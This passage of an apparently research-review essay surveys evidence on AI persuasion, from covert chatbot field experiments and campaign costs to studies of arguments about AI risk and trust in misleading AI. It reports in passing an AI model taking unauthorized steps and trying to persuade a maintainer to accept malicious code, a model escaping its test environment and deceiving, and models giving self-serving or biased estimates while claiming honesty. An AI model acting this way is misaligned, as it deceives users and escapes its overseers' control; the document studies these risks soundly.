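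The effect may also have worn off between remarks. The average effect was 0.10 SD among people who gave the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who gave it one within a week. The researchers warn that people chose what to talk about and when, so the groups may differ in other ways.

A side experiment suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion. In July 2026, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant covertly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on a basic income. Participants did not know about the assistant's instruction on either topic, but they had a whole conversation about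 social media because the researchers had paid them to raise it.

The social media effect shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, after about nine. One of the largest changes was in what people thought scientists believe. Participants who received the one-sided account were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and part of this difference remained detectable eight weeks later. Beliefs about expert opinion also matter a great deal for AI risk. A chatbot that played down how many AI researchers are worried might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

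The main experiment covers one issue over eight weeks, and its design could overstate or understate the effect of AI persuasion in ordinary use. Participants earned money for using the assistant, and the researchers had added features that led them toward economics, so ordinary users would probably have encountered the arguments even less. People would also be harder to move on an issue that already divides the parties. However, the consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. The instructions were deliberately sparing, and the researchers did not use post-training to make the models more persuasive, as a determined company could. They also dropped a planned follow-up survey because the effect was so small, which leaves it unclear how long the effect lasted.

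The study included one measure of opinion about AI, an index of seven questions. The covert group scored 0.05 SD higher than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What users notice

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues treat this as a blatant case of a chatbot pushing a political message. The claims had nothing to do with what people had asked, and users noticed quickly. The episode shows that a change to one company's system can put the same message into a huge number of conversations at once. It is unclear whether the message convinced anyone.

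The assistant in the field experiment was far more discreet than the overt chatbot, but its users were still 0.13 SD more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to say their assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt chatbot scored much higher on both measures, by 1.55 SD for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD for bias. The researchers conclude that a company could persuade more people by arguing more often or more forcefully, but would be easier to catch and would lose customers.

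The evidence that companies would lose customers is weak. People in the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant just as much. They expressed more doubt only when asked what they would do in future, and the difference was little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A company might accept an effect that small if a law threatened its main product.

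Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. An auditor could send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether the answers become more political. This would probably catch a sudden change like Grok's. It would be less useful for detecting a slant on AI regulation present since the model's release, because the auditor would have no earlier answers to compare. Comparing answers from several companies' models could help in that case, unless they all had the same slant.

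### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. People must first receive a message, and then they must accept it. Experiments usually measure only acceptance, whereas a campaign also has to pay for someone's attention. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of each persuaded voter:

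cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who are persuaded

The researchers took the share of people persuaded from their first experiment, which had 5,198 participants. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

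The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They offered no payment in one version and $1 in another. They compared the results with those from Prolific, where participants expect to be paid, and from YouTube video advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
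|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Simon reports that the published version of the paper gives a cost range of $48 to $75 for chatbots. Nearly all of that money goes toward getting people to talk to the chatbot, and running the model cost only about five cents per conversation.

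The comparison depends heavily on how persuasive Chen and colleagues assumed the video advertisement would be in real life. People in the experiment had to watch it, while someone waiting for a YouTube clip to start pays less attention. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would survive outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, which reduces a 5-point effect to 0.05 points. They made no such reduction for the chatbots. With the median answer, the advertisement would persuade 0.7% of viewers, and each persuaded voter would cost about $7.

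Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who answers a chatbot is reading what it writes. But the researchers' transcripts suggest that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than Prolific participants. If the $100 figure for advertisements is right, chatbots are cheaper only if they keep at least half to three-quarters of their experimental effect, depending on how the campaign finds people. If the $7 figure is closer, chatbots are far more expensive even if they keep all of it. Newer models are more persuasive than the one in this experiment, but they would have to be several times as persuasive to close that gap.

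Traditional advertising is also easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more views, while conversations depend on people's willingness to have them. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes at an effect of 0.05 points. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would yield 5,500. The researchers calculated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of American adults could yield 57,000 votes, but that means reaching three times as many people as the YouTube campaign. They also think the figure may be too high because a university ran the advertisement, and people respond to universities more than to other organizations.

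### Seventy-three conversations

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, says the feature reported that only 73 of 8,000 people had agreed to discuss politics with an AI for a dollar. The figure comes from the paid Meta advertisement. Chen and colleagues report that 8,253 people saw it, and that users wrote at least one message in 102 conversations and at least two in 73. Nobody asked the 8,253 people individually, and many may have scrolled past without reading, so the figure is better evidence of how easily people ignore advertisements than of how many refuse to discuss politics with an AI.

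The rate shows how little of a laboratory effect can reach the public. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion on an AI testing bill by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a campaign finds its users the same way:

average effect on everyone who sees the advertisement = 10 × 73 / 8,253 = 0.09 points

If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the large British experiment, the average shift falls to less than 0.04 points. This estimate also assumes that two messages produce the full effect, although conversations in that experiment averaged seven turns.

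Political campaigns that text voters have had similar response rates. In Wisconsin, the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text undecided voters in support of a judicial candidate. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and more than 10,000 replied, which is about 0.9%. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters targeted.

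Campaigns keep trying AI persuasion because it makes each extra conversation so cheap. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block data centers that lack local support. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, which he said was probably its most complicated decision. Some people in the political texting business told reporters for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that AI would revolutionize campaigns, while others called political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

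These response rates strongly support Simon's view of attention as a bottleneck. He thinks changing a settled view is harder still, but the evidence is more mixed. In the eight-week study, the overt conversation moved people with stronger opinions slightly less, but this pattern was no longer reliable when the researchers left out people who had started neutral. The people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may also be the hardest to convince, because they tend to follow politics closely.

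### The search for effects outside the laboratory

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary use as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

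This is weak evidence about chatbots. An AI-generated advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, and it may be no more persuasive than one made by people. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, so a four-point error in one direction could hide a one-point effect in the other. The shift of 0.09 points calculated above would be far too small to see in any election result. The lack of visible effects is therefore consistent with the laboratory findings, and is roughly what one would expect if chatbots persuade well but hardly anyone talks to the ones campaigns run.

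Tadepalli also looks at foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models described five campaigns. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report covers only campaigns that OpenAI caught, and a more skillful one would be less likely to appear in it.

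One of Tadepalli's examples concerns AI policy. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but he offers no measurement. Even without persuading readers, they could have influenced officials who were trying to judge public opinion if they made opposition to the controls look more common than it was.

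In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, and gives more weight to the weak effects seen in ordinary use than to the strong ones found in experiments. According to Huxiu, the sociologist Robb Willer told *Science* that people may be nearing the limit of how much they can be persuaded, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and others warned that every new communication technology has brought similar fears, many of them exaggerated.

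Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts changed more minds than 98% of human users did. They also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. If the researchers had not disclosed the experiment, the exchanges might have looked like ordinary discussion. But people come to this forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts did not face the usual difficulty of getting people to consider an argument. They might have had little effect in a discussion of football.

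The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists other uses already under way, such as extremist groups using AI to expand their recruitment and state-linked workers using it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. The institute, a British government body, says these cases do not show how effective such influence is. It also reports that, during its own testing, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorized steps, including trying to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

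That incident is more directly relevant to AI risk than any of the election evidence. An AI system trying to escape human control might need to convince only one maintainer or engineer, and it could contact that person directly. The low response rates of mass campaigns would offer little protection. Those rates matter more for whether AI could turn a whole population for or against a pause.

### Conversations that people start themselves

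The attention bottleneck applies mainly to persuaders who have to find an audience, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already have one. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask campaigns whether something they got from ChatGPT about a candidate or a community is true. Campaigns have responded by using software to monitor chatbot answers about them.

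It is less clear how often people ask chatbots about politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* described research for a Democratic-aligned firm in which the marketing company Evertune estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week, which would be about one for every 400 American adults. By contrast, an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections and voting made up only 0.51% of conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote about 0.01%. At the 0.51% rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

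If 650,000 weekly questions made up 5.75% of all American conversations with chatbots, the total would be only about 11 million conversations a week. This seems too low, given that Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots already had 121 million daily users worldwide in March 2025. Evertune probably counted a narrower kind of question. Neither source gives a figure for how often people ask about AI's dangers. Such questions could be more common than questions about other policies, because the person is already using AI, and a news story about it might prompt them to ask the chatbot what it thinks.

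Long relationships could also make chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues expect this as users come to trust chatbots and grow attached to them, although they note that maintaining a long relationship would also cost more. In the eight-week study, people who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.06 SD, compared with 0.02 SD for those who had not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. The participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the persuasion began, and they used it mostly for practical tasks. A companion that someone has confided in for years could have a quite different effect, and it could bring up AI regulation as something that affects it personally, as in Barnes's scenario.

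For AI risk, the social media experiment may be a better guide than the basic income one, because it measured the effect of one-sided answers once a subject had come up. Suppose that 20% of adults (an invented figure) ask a chatbot about the dangers of AI in a given month, and that one-sided answers move them by 0.17 SD. The average across all adults would shift by 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034 SD, the same shift as eight weeks of covert argument about a basic income produced. If the SD is 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is 0.85 points, almost ten times the shift from the Meta advertisement.

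The participants in that experiment discussed social media because the researchers paid them to, and people who ask about AI out of worry or curiosity might respond more or less strongly. The effect was gone after about nine weeks. A shift in opinion about AI risk would therefore last only if people kept asking and getting slanted answers, which is more likely if a chatbot is their usual source of information.

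## Experiments with arguments about AI risk

A handful of studies have tested arguments about AI risk, mostly using fixed texts or a human speaker rather than a chatbot. People who read or hear an argument that AI could destroy humanity tend to raise their estimate of the danger a little. However, several of the studies had no control group, including some that reported the most striking figures.

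### Arguments, counterarguments and music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the arguments gave reasons to think AI is dangerous, while the eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

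In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the arguments worked. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 7% of the time.

In the first round, by contrast, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Participants were not randomly assigned to rounds, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is one of the few direct signs of what happens when people hear both sides about AI risk. The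 counterarguments also came last, with no reply. A commenter on the post suggested adding a reply to each. A chatbot could reply whenever a user raised an objection.

The music argument makes the results harder to trust. It ranked third in how compelling people found it but third from last at raising their estimates. AI Impacts had introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, and some participants may have accepted that description. Part of the small rise in the main round could therefore come from reading anything presented as an argument for AI risk, or from answering the same question twice.

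An appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive argument, although campaigners often use it. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. Their own initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the experts' figure gave many of them a reason to lower their estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand were the most persuasive, ahead of arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent.

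How people entered their answers seemed to matter more than most of the arguments. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made a low answer feel acceptable. Those who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice.

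### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger change in a live audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then posed questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

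The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the change. The survey offered seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighboring ones, so the median could jump when a few people crossed the boundary. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But attendees described their earlier familiarity only after the event, so those impressed by the talk might have understated it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers weak support for the idea that experts are hard to persuade. It gave AI experts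 short readings on AI safety and found a slight rise in concern that could easily be due to chance.

The Harvard survey had no control group, and people who attend a talk about a book with that title are unlike the general public. Before the talk, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to report a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour. The survey had respondents assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and its lowest option was "under 5%," which combined the low answers that AI Impacts had offered separately. Both choices could have raised the estimates.

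Even so, this audience's estimates rose despite the counterarguments it heard, while estimates in the first round of the AI Impacts survey fell. Possible explanations are that Soares could answer each objection or that his listeners were already inclined to agree.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports far more success with much less effort. Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. One cited worried experts, one explained how an AI might take its goals too literally, one compared humanity to a child in charge of a company, and one told a story about gradually losing control. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% more supportive of federal regulation.

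Most of this reported increase in concern could come from the design of Wilson's study. Participants did not rate their concern before reading. They answered one question about whether the text had changed it, which made the purpose of the study obvious. They could choose "less concerned," "no change," or one of three degrees of "more concerned," so someone clicking at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after an argument, only 20% gave a higher number afterward.

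The comparison between the texts is fairer, because all four groups answered the same questions. The story did best on both concern and regulation, though the differences could be due to chance. The "effect size" for concern measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern equally. Wilson nevertheless describes it as showing that the material had a moderate impact.

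### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, participants heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

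By the August sessions, more details had emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. When Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with this story, participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

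The incident probably helped, but comparing the two rounds cannot show by how much, because Engagious made other changes to the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The published findings do not include the number of participants or their dial scores.

An incident might persuade people whom a warning does not, because accepting Altman's warning requires some trust in Altman, while journalists and outside experts can examine a documented escape. Such an escape shows that a model can break out of a test. This falls far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction, though listeners may not distinguish between the two.

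Participants supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these six measures, which did not include a pause. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. If larger samples show the same pattern, a campaign for incident reports would not first need to convince people that AI poses an extinction risk.

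Engagious also tested a script that promised great benefits from AI, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. An AI company's campaign might make more modest promises, so this result doesn't show that optimistic messages fail in general.

### Message against messenger

The poor results for company leaders raise the question of how much the messenger matters. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a paper published by the IZA institute in Bonn, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. They separately varied whether the text was positive or negative and whether it came from a scientist or a news outlet.

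On a scale from –100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's environmental effect at 8.5 on average. Positive texts raised this rating by 20.5 points, and negative texts lowered it by 29.4. The source of the text made almost no difference. Negative texts lowered the rating by 28.4 points when they came from a scientist and by 30.4 when they came from the news.

Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies moved much less. Negative texts raised it by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length, and the 4.2-point drop after positive texts could be due to chance. Changing people's beliefs about AI evidently does not change their policy views as much.

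This experiment concerns pollution and energy use, so its results apply to catastrophic risk only by inference. However, the negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, even though they discussed only energy and emissions. Bad news about data centers might therefore make people more receptive to warnings about AI in general. The positive text had no such wider effect, perhaps because it was about saving energy in buildings, while the negative texts were about AI more broadly.

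These results are consistent with the reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei, because a scientist and a journalist are outsiders, while the head of an AI company profits from the technology he warns about.

### Whether to talk about extinction

Some people who worry about extinction think campaigns should say little about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. They advise campaigns to talk about jobs and children, and to use the resulting public pressure to win measures that also reduce the larger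 risks.

One study tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes an opinion. One message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. In the AI Impacts survey, the arguments that people rated most compelling were often not the ones that raised their estimates, which is another reason for caution. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

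The last step of the strategy is untested. A parent who is angry about chatbots may demand age limits, which would do nothing to stop an advanced system from escaping human control. Engagious did find a script that led from everyday harms to catastrophic ones, but the catastrophic harms were believable only when the script included the OpenAI incident.

People who care mainly about AI's present harms have a different objection. They fear that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real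 headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which could mean that existential risk distracted them from those harms. However, this difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur among the 4,800 people in the third experiment.

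This is the most reliable evidence on extinction warnings because it comes from large samples, with random assignment and a control group. It fits other signs that people can hold several attitudes to AI at once. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), for example, about 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70% were worried about the risks.

But institutions may behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee that spends its session on either bias or extinction may never get to the other, even if voters can worry about both.

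Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction, which is also compatible with the ranking that Trippenbach and colleagues found. Warnings about extinction seem to be able to increase belief in the danger without reducing other concerns, yet still be a poor way to get people to sign a petition.

### What chatbots tell people about AI by default

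Many people may get their arguments about AI risk from a chatbot that nobody has told to persuade them. Kauk obtained a median estimate of 10% from 241 models. This is close to the 11% median among participants in the AI Impacts survey, although the two questions differed. It is twice the 5% median among AI researchers.

The answer depends partly on the model. Kauk estimated that a typical model's answer rose from 7% at the cheapest prices to 13% at the most expensive, so people who use cheaper models may get a more reassuring number. The models agreed much more about the most likely cause of disaster, naming loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, ahead of malicious use, competition between developers and organizational failures. This could affect which policies people support, since people who fear loss of control have less reason to be satisfied with rules against misuse.

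Other default answers are favorable to AI. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models included AI in 75% of their lists of advice on investment, study, careers and startups. The paper also cites a survey by Bojic and colleagues in which models gave more positive answers than humans did about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Models can also give biased forecasts without disclosing the bias. Betley and colleagues showed models a tweet that criticized language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely any company was to reach AGI with this technology. The company tagged should not have affected the answer, but Claude's estimates favored Anthropic, and its reasoning mostly did not disclose this.

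In another test, a user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. Extinction risk is at least as hard to check as the number of giraffe spots, and a model might have values that favor a high or a low estimate. However, the biases were often small, and none of these tests asked about extinction.

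Newer models may be less biased toward the companies that made them. Finke and Casper found that four companies' models favored their maker, and that each company's newest model did so the least. They warn that this may only be because newer models are better at recognizing when they are being tested.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured whether people change their minds when an AI argues about catastrophic AI risk or about a law meant to prevent it. The study by Hewitt and colleagues comes closest, since 34 of its 65 proposals concerned chatbots. About 44% of participants who discussed those proposals with an AI said it had changed their views. But the researchers prompted the models only to act as discussion partners, and none of the proposals dealt with catastrophic risk.

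The 2025 *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* instructed models to persuade on topics that included whether schools should allow generative AI, but it had no control group. The eight-week experiment on a universal basic income is still the closest field test.

An experiment on AI risk could randomly assign people to one of six activities:

- talking with a chatbot that argues the risk is serious
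- talking with a chatbot that argues the risk is exaggerated
- talking with a chatbot that presents both sides and answers objections to each
- asking an ordinary chatbot about AI risk, with no instruction to persuade
- reading a fixed text that makes the main points of the first chatbot
- talking with a chatbot about something unrelated

Comparing the two opposing chatbots would show whether it is easier to alarm people or to reassure them. The balanced chatbot would test whether counterarguments still lower people's estimates of the risk when a chatbot can respond to them. Comparing the first chatbot with the fixed text would show how much conversation adds to the persuasive effect. The researchers should use models from several companies, in case a model argues less well for rules that would restrict its maker.

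Participants would type their estimate of the risk as a number and answer separate questions about incident reports, compulsory testing, a pause, and trust in AI companies. They could also have the chance to write to a legislator. The researchers would repeat the questions after a month and after a year.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need roughly:

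people per group = 15.7 × (SD ÷ difference)²

If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100 people per group, or 6,500 in all. Detecting a 1.3-point difference, the size of the change in the AI Impacts survey, would take about 5,800 per group, or 35,000 in all. The large British study of political persuasion had more than twice that many participants.

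## Experiments on trust, labels and warnings

If easily produced persuasion erodes trust, people should start to doubt honest sources along with dishonest ones. If people adapt to it, they should get better at rejecting misleading arguments while still accepting good ones. Experiments have tested parts of both predictions, using conspiracy theories, economic policy, fake videos and news photographs. None dealt with AI risk, and most measured opinions within minutes.

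### Trust in an AI that misleads

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant named the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against each person's theory, and in three of the four experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

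The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions and hardly ever refused to promote a theory. Debunking had an advantage only in the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward it.

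Participants also rated their general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. Trust rose by 0.52 points among people whose AI had promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 among those whose AI had argued against one. The gap was similar in the second experiment, but it was not statistically significant. People also thought the AI promoting conspiracy theories made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. The researchers suggest that this AI seemed more cooperative because it supported an idea the participant already found partly credible.

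Trust did not fall, so deception does not automatically reduce users' trust in an AI. The misleading AI also gained no less trust than the other one, which suggests that people are not as good at noticing deception as the adaptation argument assumes. But participants gave these ratings before the researchers told them about the false claims. People might well trust a chatbot less if they later discover that it lied to them about an AI company.

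The same experiments offer some support for adaptation, because corrections worked. After the misleading conversations, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI then rebutted its claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. Conditions for the correction were nearly ideal, because it came immediately, everyone had to take part, and the second AI had a full transcript of the first conversation. A voter who hears a false story about an AI accident from a chatbot at home will probably never receive a correction tailored to that conversation.

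People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for the theory, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. If the same is true of AI risk, a chatbot could convince many people of a false claim that few of them would pass on. However, nobody in the experiment published a post.

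### Whether people argue back

People may defend their opinions less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

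In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in arguing with it and so were more open to its arguments.

Other studies have not found that an AI persuades better when people know what it is. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct participants' false political beliefs when they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Believing that the partner was an expert made people change their beliefs more, but believing that it was ChatGPT did not. A medical review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, cites a study of 554 people in which an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were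 talking to a human.

The topics of these conversations may explain part of the disagreement. People don't need an expert to decide when to exercise, so an unknown human has no special authority on that question. On vaccines or election fraud, a human who seems knowledgeable may have more authority than a chatbot. AI risk involves both kinds of question, because it includes matters of fact, such as whether a model escaped a test, and matters of value, such as how much risk a society should accept.

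Some people also listen to AI because they think it is neutral. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports Zakary Tormala's finding that people were more willing to hear opposing views from an AI than from a human. They believed that AI had no intent to persuade, no bias and a great deal of information. If an AI company instructed a chatbot to argue against a testing law, this belief would make people more willing to listen, even though the company intended to persuade them. Labels and warnings are meant to change what people believe about the source.

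### Labels on AI-written messages

The simplest warning is a label saying that AI wrote a message. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels for some content. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third of them that an "expert AI model" had written it and another third that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

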